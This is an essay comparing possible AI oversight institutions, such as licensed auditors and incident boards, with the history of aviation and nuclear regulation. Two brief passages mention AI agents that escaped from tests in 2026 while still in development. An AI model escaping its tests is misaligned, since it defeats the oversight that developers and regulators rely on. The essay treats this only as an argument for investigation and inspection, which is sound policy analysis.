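One proposal is for governments to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The government would set a safety standard, and several licensed firms would compete to check whether developers met it. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit behind the idea, argues that competing firms would improve their methods faster than legislators could rewrite a law, and that the government could revoke the licence of a firm whose work proved unreliable. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which follows this model.

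California adopted part of the idea in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit. California has therefore begun to organise the supply of auditors before deciding how much auditing the law should require.

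Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares licensed verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. Like licensed verifiers, the agencies had government certification. Any penalty for a bad rating was years away, while an agency that refused to give the top rating lost business immediately. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and price.

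Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts much of the diagnosis. He told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff", and he sees government oversight as the remedy. But the threat of losing a licence deters bad audits only if the government discovers them in time. A verifier that overlooked ordinary fraud risks might be caught within months, whereas the audits of one that overlooked a small chance of catastrophe would look fine until the catastrophe happened.

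Government testers could check verifiers without waiting for an accident by repeating a random sample of their work, as tax authorities do with returns. This would take skills and money, and the American centre's $10 million a year would not cover much of it. A regulator could also assign verifiers to developers, which would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the competition that is supposed to drive better methods. That is a problem for a pure lottery, but a regulator could assign more work to verifiers whose findings held up in the repeat tests, so that they competed to satisfy the regulator rather than the company.

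Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that when an audit exists only to satisfy a law, companies tend to do the minimum and auditors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements stop companies from testing just for show. Both could be right, because a mandate would force reluctant companies to do something while giving willing ones a low target.

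### The boiler inspectors

Industry has built its own auditing capacity before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, according to Koivula and Tlaie, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and certify medical devices.

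The boiler association's founders had strong reasons to want honest inspections. An exploding boiler could destroy its owner's business, and a careless inspection could cost members money because the association also insured the boilers. AI developers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and insurers can't easily price a risk that might affect the whole world at once. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that make developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

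Boilers were also easier to learn on. Germany had thousands of them, so a new inspector could see many sound and many faulty ones within a few years. There are perhaps eight frontier developers, and a trainee auditor may examine one or two a year.

In a well-known later failure, TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that turned out in 2010 to have been filling many of them with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it. TÜV's inspectors concentrated on procedures and documents, and they announced their visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone.

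## How long did aviation regulation take to make flying safer?

Aviation offers one of the longest records for comparison with AI institutions, because governments have counted plane crashes for about a century. American regulation began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. The delay was arguably shorter, since few people could buy an airline ticket before the Air Mail Act of 1925 gave airlines a steady income. Britain regulated flying earlier, in 1920.

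### A slow start

According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History*, early pilots flew at 200 to 500 feet so they could follow roads and railways, and landed at night by the light of bonfires. Industry leaders asked for federal rules because they thought aviation couldn't reach its commercial potential without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 told the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, enforce traffic rules and investigate accidents, so American aviation reached the first two stages of maturity, founding and legal authority, at almost the same time.

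The rules did not make flying safe for some time. Time's *1.66% Safer* (1930) used government figures to estimate that a passenger who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled planes might expect to die in the 282nd year, after about 2.8 million miles. Crashes killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935. The next two years had far fewer miles flown per passenger death than 1933, according to Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940).

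The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created an independent aviation authority with a separate board to investigate accidents. In 1939, nine airline passengers died in about 733 million passenger-miles, or one per 81 million. The law was probably too new to explain much of this low rate, which *Time* attributed to training, supervision, operating rules and better equipment. The 1945 rate was 2.2 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, according to *Safety Record* (1946), a newspaper item. That was below the 1944 rate of 2.9 for cars. If all these sources count miles in the same way, flying became about 16 times safer between 1930 and 1945.

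We could therefore date the first measurable fall in harm to about 13 to 19 years after the 1926 Act. The fifth stage also requires attributing the fall to the institution, which is harder because airliners improved so much in the same period.

### After the Grand Canyon

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying by sight in uncongested airspace. American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and the government had done little to prevent such collisions.

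Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill on 21 May. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* reports that President Eisenhower asked Congress on 13 June to act quickly. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, three months after Monroney introduced the bill, although the FAA's history gives the interval as two months. The new agency opened on 31 December. The law came 26 months after the 1956 collision, and a working regulator followed four months later.

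The agency inherited much of its staff and many of its rules, which partly explains the speed. It was responding to the collisions and to airlines' plans to introduce jets soon. Congress had already passed a law in 1957 to modernise the airways.

### Investigators and confidential reports

For 40 years the bodies that investigated crashes also had other aviation duties, such as writing safety rules. This created a conflict of interest, because a bad rule might have contributed to a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened on 1 April 1967, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*. It was independent but still part of the Department of Transportation. Congress decided in 1974 that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies, and the board left the department in April 1975.

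The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* reports that recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations the agency has closed. This figure measures influence rather than safety, and it excludes recommendations that are still open.

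Investigators learn only from flights that go badly wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. In the late 1990s the FAA added programmes in which airline staff could report problems without punishment.

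Regulators have used such reports to make cockpit warnings more reliable. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, but crews reported that some alerts seemed false or overcautious, and pilots were learning to ignore them. Analysts identified what triggered the false alerts, and the industry made two changes that reduced them, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

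### The safety team of 1997

Thirteen major fatal accidents on U.S. airlines killed 841 people between July 1994 and January 1997. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years, and the government, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue it.

The team started with the deadliest kinds of accident. AeroSafety World (2007) describes how one group studied ten well-documented crashes in which pilots had flown a working aircraft into the ground. The group reconstructed each crash, listed everything that had gone wrong, and proposed 106 remedies, scoring each for how well it would work. A second group rejected remedies that were too expensive, too slow or technically impractical. Members had agreed beforehand to carry out whatever the team decided. By October 2007 they had completed 40 of 65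 projects.

AeroSafety World reports a 73 percent reduction in risk, at a cost of $540 million over 13 years. The 73 percent is an estimate of how much the completed projects would have reduced the risk in a set of past accidents. The FAA reports that the risk of death fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's measures. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* overstates the team's effect by attributing the whole 83 percent to its measures.

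The baseline also makes the team's effect look larger than it was. Based on the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*, American airlines had 0.075 fatal accidents per 100 million aircraft-miles in 1990–93 and 0.071 in 1994–96, so fatal accidents were no more frequent during the crisis. Deaths per mile were more than seven times higher because the accidents were much deadlier. Some of the later fall in deaths would have happened without the team.

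But safety did improve beyond its earlier normal level. In 2000 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that growing traffic could bring nine fatal commercial accidents a year by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same. In 2007 there was one. NEXTOR (2019), a university research consortium, put the risk of death on a US airline flight at 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 and 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15.

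### Accident rates by decade

The American rates below are calculated from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' table, which gives only two years per decade for the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The worldwide figures come from MIT News' *Study*, which reports research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. The decades in that research start two years earlier (1968–77 for the 1970s, and so on).

| Decade | US fatal accidents per 100 million aircraft-miles | Worldwide risk of death per boarding | Main American institutional steps |
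|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 0.98 | — | FAA opens (end of 1958); NTSB opens (1967) |
| 1970s | 0.21 | 1 in 350,000 | NTSB fully independent (1975); NASA takes over incident reports (1976) |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 1 in 750,000 | Congress requires collision-avoidance equipment (1987) |
| 1990s | 0.059 | 1 in 1.3 million | Industry-government safety team (1997) |
| 2000s | 0.030 | 1 in 2.7 million | National pooling of airlines' safety data (about 2008) |
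| 2010s | — | 1 in 7.9 million | Airlines must run safety management systems (by 2018) |
| 2018–22 | — | 1 in 13.7 million | Reform of aircraft certification (2020) |

Both rates fell in every decade, and the worldwide risk fell by about half or more each time. No single law produced an obvious drop. The largest American improvement, between the 1960s and 1970s, came after the FAA opened, but in the same years jets replaced piston-engined airliners, whose engines failed more often.

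The figures have several weaknesses. The American series has counted small commuter planes since 1997, and it includes the four airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. Without those four airliners, the rate for the 2000s would be 0.025. Rates per mile also make long flights look safer, because accidents cluster around take-off and landing. The average American flight grew from about 530 miles in 1980 to 730 in 2009. An article published by ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, listed nine different measures of safety in recent use.

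The answer also depends on whether we measure death rates or total deaths. Between the early 1950s and the mid-1990s, American passenger-miles grew almost 35-fold while annual deaths stayed about the same. The public mostly hears about crashes, so it could reasonably have thought flying was no safer.

### Aircraft or institutions?

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jets into four generations and gives their latest fatal accident rates per million flights as 2.45 for the first, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. These differences aren't due to technology alone. Airlines had mostly retired the first generation by the early 1980s, so its rate also reflects the training, air traffic control and rules of that time.

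By a rough calculation from Airbus' data, flying the same kinds of aircraft more safely cut the fatal accident rate of jets by about 45 percent over the past 20 years, and replacing them with newer kinds cut the remaining rate by about 60 percent. In 2005 jets had 0.39 fatal accidents per million flights. Second-generation jets made 10 percent of flights that year, third-generation jets 68 percent and fourth-generation jets 22 percent. If each generation had crashed at the latest rate Airbus gives for it, the 2005 fleet's rate would have been about 0.21. The same calculation for the 2025 fleet, which is 41 percent third-generation and 59 percent fourth-generation, gives about 0.08.

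This split depends heavily on a single starting year, which had about nine fatal accidents. With six, the first reduction would be about 17 percent instead of 45. The newest aircraft also look safer than they are because richer airlines with better-trained crews tend to buy them, and Airbus has an interest in selling them.

A comparison between countries suggests that institutions matter a lot. Manufacturers sell the same models all over the world, yet in 2018–22 the risk of death per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Barnett and Reig Torra grouped countries by their safety records, which exaggerates the gap. NEXTOR grouped them by level of development instead and put the risk in 2008–15 at 1 in 20 million for rich countries and 1 in 1 million for the least developed. Older aircraft and worse-equipped airports in poor countries may explain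 part of that twentyfold difference.

No data can fully separate the effects of technology and institutions, because they worked together. Terrain warning systems are a technology, but regulators required airlines to install them after investigators had shown how often crews flew into mountains. Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB all contributed, but does not try to estimate how much each did. Institutions probably account for a substantial share of the improvement in safety, but nobody can give a figure such as a third or a half.

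### Checking other countries' regulators

Fifty-two governments signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944. It created ICAO, a United Nations agency that sets common standards for civil aviation. Each government was responsible for applying these standards to its own airlines, but for decades nobody systematically checked whether governments did so.

In 1992 the United States began assessing foreign regulators itself, and it could bar airlines from adding American routes if their home country's oversight was weak. ICAO introduced mandatory audits of national regulators in 1999, 55 years after the Chicago Convention. It still can't fine a government that fails an audit, but it publishes the results, and other governments can restrict that country's airlines. The international network of AI safety institutes has no common standards and no power to inspect its members, which puts it at an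 earlier stage than aviation regulation was in 1944.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA's worst recent failure came after it had been regulating for 60 years. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died.

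The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the problem could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life. On 10 March 2019 the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European regulator had done so.

The House transportation committee found that the FAA had lost much of its ability to check Boeing's work. American law has long let regulators delegate certification tasks to manufacturers' employees, who know the design best. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more, partly to get aircraft approved faster. By the time of the MAX, a few dozen FAA staff were overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf. Boeing had played down the MAX's new software, and key FAA officials did not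 understand how much power the software had.

Accident statistics showed no sign of trouble before the MAX crashes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, people in the industry regarded 2017 as the safest year ever. A regulator can lose capacity for years while its safety record improves, because existing good designs and habits keep preventing accidents. The loss shows up only in new designs. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the MAX 0.27 fatal hull losses (crashes that kill someone and destroy the aircraft) per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 models. Two crashes are too few for a reliable rate, but the newer design should have been safer.

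President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on 27 December 2020, 26 months after the Lion Air crash. Congress had taken just as long to act after the Grand Canyon collision. The act made the FAA approve the individual employees who do the work it delegates to manufacturers, protected those employees from pressure by their managers, and required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems. The FAA finished the rule on those systems only in April 2024. Three months earlier, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that held it in place.

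Lawmakers who want to license private auditors for AI are proposing a similar delegation. The FAA had decades of experience and far more engineers than any AI safety institute, yet it struggled to oversee the people who did checks on its behalf.

### What AI can borrow

Accident investigation should transfer well to AI. After AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, the European Commission had to write to the companies for details. An independent board with a legal right of access to logs and staff could have established what happened and shared the lessons with every developer. Such a board would not need regulatory powers, and the NTSB began with 185 staff, which suggests governments could afford one. If companies kept complete logs, AI investigators could probably reconstruct events more easily than crash investigators can.

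Confidential reporting should transfer to AI too. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) recommends that the industry copy aviation's anonymous, non-punitive reporting and data sharing. California's 15-day rule serves a different purpose, because it requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, which can penalise them. The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that individual employees will reveal more to a neutral body. They would also need protection from their employers, since AI companies, unlike airlines, may treat the details of a near miss as trade secrets.

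Aviation companies wanted strict rules because frightened people don't fly. This motive is weaker for AI companies because a crash kills an airline's own customers, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the product. Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, studied how aviation companies were adopting AI and found little sign that competition was leading them to compromise on safety. They adopted it cautiously, starting where a failure would not endanger a flight. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, presents this approach as a possible model for AI safety standards.

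Hunt's argument was reasonable when he made it, two years before ChatGPT. It was about companies that already had a strict regulator, expensive accidents and a century of habits. Frontier AI companies had none of these when they began releasing general-purpose models to hundreds of millions of people. His findings are better evidence that strong institutions make companies careful than that AI companies will be careful without them.

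Other parts of aviation's experience don't transfer to frontier AI. Regulators could learn quickly because accidents were frequent and left wreckage that was impossible to hide. American airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 alone. By the time crashes became rare, investigators could study decades of cases to work out what usually came before one. Frontier AI has no such collection, so a safety team trying to copy the 1997 method would struggle to find ten well-documented catastrophes.

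Engineers also understand why aircraft fly and why they break. They can bend a wing until it snaps, compare the result with their calculations, and estimate how often a part will fail. Hunt noted that machine-learning models are much more opaque than ordinary software. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a frontier model's behaviour.

He also pointed out that AI has shorter development cycles than aviation, and the gap has grown since. The four generations of jets entered service in 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988, and airlines still fly the last two. A lesson learned from one crash could protect passengers on similar aircraft for 30 years. Congress took 26 months to legislate after the Grand Canyon collision, and again after the Lion Air crash. The aircraft in service hardly changed in either period, whereas AI models improve greatly in that time.

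## How long did nuclear regulation take to become effective?

Serious reactor accidents are rare, so nuclear regulators, like AI regulators, have had few disasters to learn from. In this respect, nuclear power resembles frontier AI more than aviation does. American law first covered commercial reactors in 1954, but the clearest evidence of improvement dates from the late 1980s, more than 30 years later. International inspectors visited Iraq for almost two decades without discovering its secret nuclear weapons programme.

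### One commission with three jobs

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. It made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors, mainly because American officials feared losing what one of them called a "nuclear power race" with Britain and the Soviet Union. The AEC now had to run the weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards.

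*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history by historians at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety were incompatible jobs for a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1955 one AEC commissioner warned that "unnecessary regulation" could kill nuclear power before it got started. The next year the AEC approved construction of Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, despite the reservations of its expert advisory committee. The reactor partly melted down in 1966.

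The AEC's staff drafted rules on radiation, fuel and operators' qualifications soon after the 1954 act. But nobody knew enough to write general standards for reactor design, partly because steel and other materials had not yet been observed after years inside a reactor. The staff therefore judged each application separately, and the AEC let companies start building before it had settled every safety question. The chairman of the advisory committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Under the EU's code of practice, deciding whether a frontier AI risk is acceptable is similarly a matter of judgement, but the developers make the first judgement themselves.

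Public trust in the AEC collapsed around 1970, amid disputes over waste heat, radiation limits and emergency cooling. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of it. That autumn the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry no longer to expect the commission to fight its battles.

Soon after 1954, people suggested separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but the idea seemed premature while the industry was so small. Congress separated the two in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, when President Nixon wanted an agency that could license reactors faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, so the United States took 20 years to remove a conflict of interest that was visible almost from the start.

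### Three Mile Island

The new agency soon faced a serious accident. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

Four years later, on 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel did not make this clear. Emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the flow of water from the pumps. About half the core melted. Over the next few days, about 144,000 people left the area.

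Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, stressed how minor the original fault at Three Mile Island was. He chaired the commission that President Carter appointed two weeks after the accident. Regulators had mostly prepared for a large pipe to break, and had paid much less attention to a small failure that operators made worse. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. The same failure to share warnings preceded the TWA crash of 1974.

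Nuclear regulation was already partly effective before the reforms that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Because the AEC could not calculate the odds of an accident, it had required several layers of protection, including a strong containment building. The containment held, which prevented the worst outcome. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Over the next two decades, studies of the surrounding population found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

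The NRC stopped issuing operating licences and did not grant another full-power licence until August 1980. It tightened operator training and testing, set up an office to analyse reports from all plants, and stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every site.

### Why utilities obeyed an inspectorate without legal powers

Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. The industry page *our history* describes INPO as a response to the Kemeny commission's recommendations. But INPO's leaders told the NRC that many in the industry had already seen the need for a joint safety body in April and May, months before the commission reported in October.

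INPO sends teams of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to examine how plants operate. The teams watch people at work, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere, and rate the plant. By 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It also accredits training programmes and circulates lessons from faults, which would have filled the gap that Three Mile Island exposed.

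INPO cannot issue fines, and Claims Journal (2010) attributes its influence mainly to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private reviews. The executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where those whose plants perform poorly have to answer for them. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal plants.

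A drawback of INPO's privacy is that outsiders cannot see which plants it considers weak. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* defends this privacy because people will not criticise one another frankly in public.

Operators also had financial reasons to respond to peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, and since 1975 federal law has made every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant. Operators also feared that another meltdown might close the whole industry. In addition, the NRC could shut a plant down, which INPO could not. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company replaced its top managers only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987, having found that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

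*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, and that by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million. In less than six years, it had become many times larger than METR is today, with a guaranteed income from the companies it inspected. The paper also reports that the industry had 71 full-scale control room simulators in 1988, up from 12 in 1979.

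### What improved, and when

The best comparison of plants before and after 1979 comes from David and colleagues, who studied 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991 and estimated the chance that a running reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly. Such shutdowns matter because most begin with a scram, an emergency stop that puts extreme stress on equipment and could turn a small fault into a serious one. The estimates account for how recently a plant had refuelled and the length of its last outage.

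The risk of an unplanned shutdown was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91 than in 1976–79, so most of the improvement came at least seven years after the accident. Risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none. The largest reductions were at plants that had been among the worst.

This is good evidence that reactors ran more safely, but weaker evidence that the reforms were responsible. Every American plant went through the reforms, so there was no comparison group. Operators were also gaining experience, and plants that did unusually badly in the late 1970s would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Still, the huge expansion of training was aimed at the errors that had caused the accident, and it very likely made some difference.

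Other measures start too late to show how plants performed before the accident. NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that significant events, such as a shutdown with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency reactor shutdowns (scrams) fell from over 500 a year to about 50 in the same period. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's lobby group, NEI, reports that the median plant's capability factor rose from 62.7 percent in 1980, its baseline year, to 91.1 percent in 2000. Capability factor is roughly the share of a plant's possible output that it was available to produce.

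Using 1980 as a baseline overstates the industry's later improvement, because many plants were making changes that year after the Three Mile Island accident. The average American reactor produced about 65 percent of its maximum output in 1978 and about 56 percent in 1980, and it did not return to the 1978 level until about 1990. The reforms made plants less productive for a decade, although state regulators and ageing equipment also contributed.

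High output does not always mean greater safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* says that plants increased their output partly by servicing safety equipment while the reactor was running, which leaves that equipment unavailable in an emergency. INPO's president also warned the NRC in 1989 that too much emphasis on scrams and outages could encourage unsafe practices. For example, an operator worried about a plant's statistics might hesitate to shut down a faulty reactor. AI regulators will face the same difficulty if they judge companies by how many incidents those companies report.

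Progress was also slow where the NRC had to write new rules. The commission ordered its staff to draft a rule on plant maintenance in June 1988, adopted it in June 1991 and began enforcing it in July 1996, eight years after the order. Progress was not permanent, either. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that Congress weakened the push for safety in the 1990s. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone the inspection that found the hole.

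### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The lessons of Three Mile Island had not reached the Soviet Union by 26 April 1986, when operators at Chernobyl turned off safety systems for a test, lost control of the reactor and caused an explosion that spread radioactive material across Europe. The reactor had no containment building. By September, governments had agreed a treaty requiring countries to notify one another quickly of such accidents.

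An international version of INPO took longer to set up. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989, 37 months after the Chernobyl explosion. Like INPO, WANO reviews plants in private, but it had to work across rival political blocs, and many of its members were state enterprises that could not easily lose their insurance or their customers.

In 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, 36 years after the United States had separated regulation from promotion. That March, a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan opened an independent regulator in September 2012, and its new safety rules took effect in July 2013. The first reactor restarted under those rules in August 2015. Within a year of the accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for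 a long loss of power, and it required most of them to comply by the end of 2016.

The history of the AEC's mistake was public, and Japanese officials had decades to learn from it. Apparently, officials can know that an institution failed in another country and still keep the same arrangement until it fails in their own.

### Did strict licensing do more harm than good?

The Yankee Rowe reactor in Massachusetts cost about $39 million and took four years, from 1956 to 1960, to go from a construction permit application to an operating licence. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire took 17 years, from 1973 to 1990, and cost over $6 billion. Seabrook was more than six times as powerful, but each unit of its capacity cost about 23 times as much, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for general inflation.

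Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as a natural experiment that made safety regulation suddenly and permanently stricter. A consulting firm hired by the industry complained in 1994 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "pricing nuclear power out" of the market, and its chairman at the time conceded that some of its rules might have cost more than they were worth. Critics can add that utilities that gave up on reactors mostly burned coal, which kills people every year through air pollution, and a regulator that looks only at reactor accidents would not count those deaths.

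The case against the NRC is weaker on timing. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The NRC licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980. Seabrook was also unusual, because Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation and opponents fought the plant in court and protested at the site.

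Some of the cost came from weak early regulation. Because the AEC let companies build before it had answered the safety questions, owners later had to modify plants that were finished or under construction. Stricter rules in the 1960s would have slowed the first reactors but might have made later ones cheaper. An accident can also cost more than years of regulation. Three Mile Island cost billions of dollars in losses, clean-up and lawsuits, and after Chernobyl 78 percent of Americans in one poll opposed building more nuclear plants.

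### The inspectors who missed Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and it opened in 1957. Its early inspections, known as safeguards, covered only particular materials and plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The IAEA agreed the standard terms for these comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s.

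Under the standard terms, a government declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits. The weakness is that the checks start from the government's own declaration.

Iraq's agreement took effect in 1972, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at the same research centre, in buildings inspectors hadn't visited. The old agreements let the IAEA ask to inspect undeclared places, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden programme.

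IAEA member states approved the remedy, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, about six years after the discovery. A government that accepts it has to report much more, including nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary, and it took until about 2010 for 100 countries to bring it into force.

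Safeguards may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The effect of safeguards is hard to prove, because alliances, sanctions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself probably explain much of the difference. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee an effective response. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's declaration did not match their measurements, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

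The table applies the five stages of maturity to both systems. The dates for stages 3 and 4 are rough judgements.

| Stage | American reactor safety | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Founded | 1946 (AEC); 1975 (NRC) | 1957 |
| 2. Legal authority | 1954 | 1970, through the treaty |
| 3. Staffed and equipped | Partly in the 1950s; fully in the 1980s | 1970s for declared sites; 1990s for hidden ones |
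| 4. Routine use | 1960s | 1970s |
| 5. Shown to reduce harm | 1986–91, judging by unplanned shutdowns | Not shown |

Safeguards were in routine use in Iraq for 19 years while a nuclear weapons programme grew. AI institutions could fail in the same way if companies submit only the models they intend to sell and testers never see the ones used internally. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 were still in development, a stage that the EU's law mostly exempts.

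### Could the IAEA be a model for AI?

Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an equivalent body for AI could work. National regulators would require developers to notify them of large training runs, and an International AI Agency would check that each country's rules met a common standard. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes and eventually inspect data centres. Countries that refused to take part would be barred from importing the most advanced chips.

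Chips make Belfield's plan plausible. Many steps in making them involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the controlled goods with both nuclear and civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less effective if developers could make powerful models with far fewer chips. Theft is another problem, because models, unlike uranium, can be copied.

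In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the IAEA historian Röhrlich warns against simple analogies. The agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and Eisenhower proposed it partly to promote nuclear energy and shape the new world order, which complicates the common story that the horror of the bombing persuaded leaders to control the technology. Governments adopted the inspections they could agree on, not the most reliable ones available. Most of the later crises centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ended.

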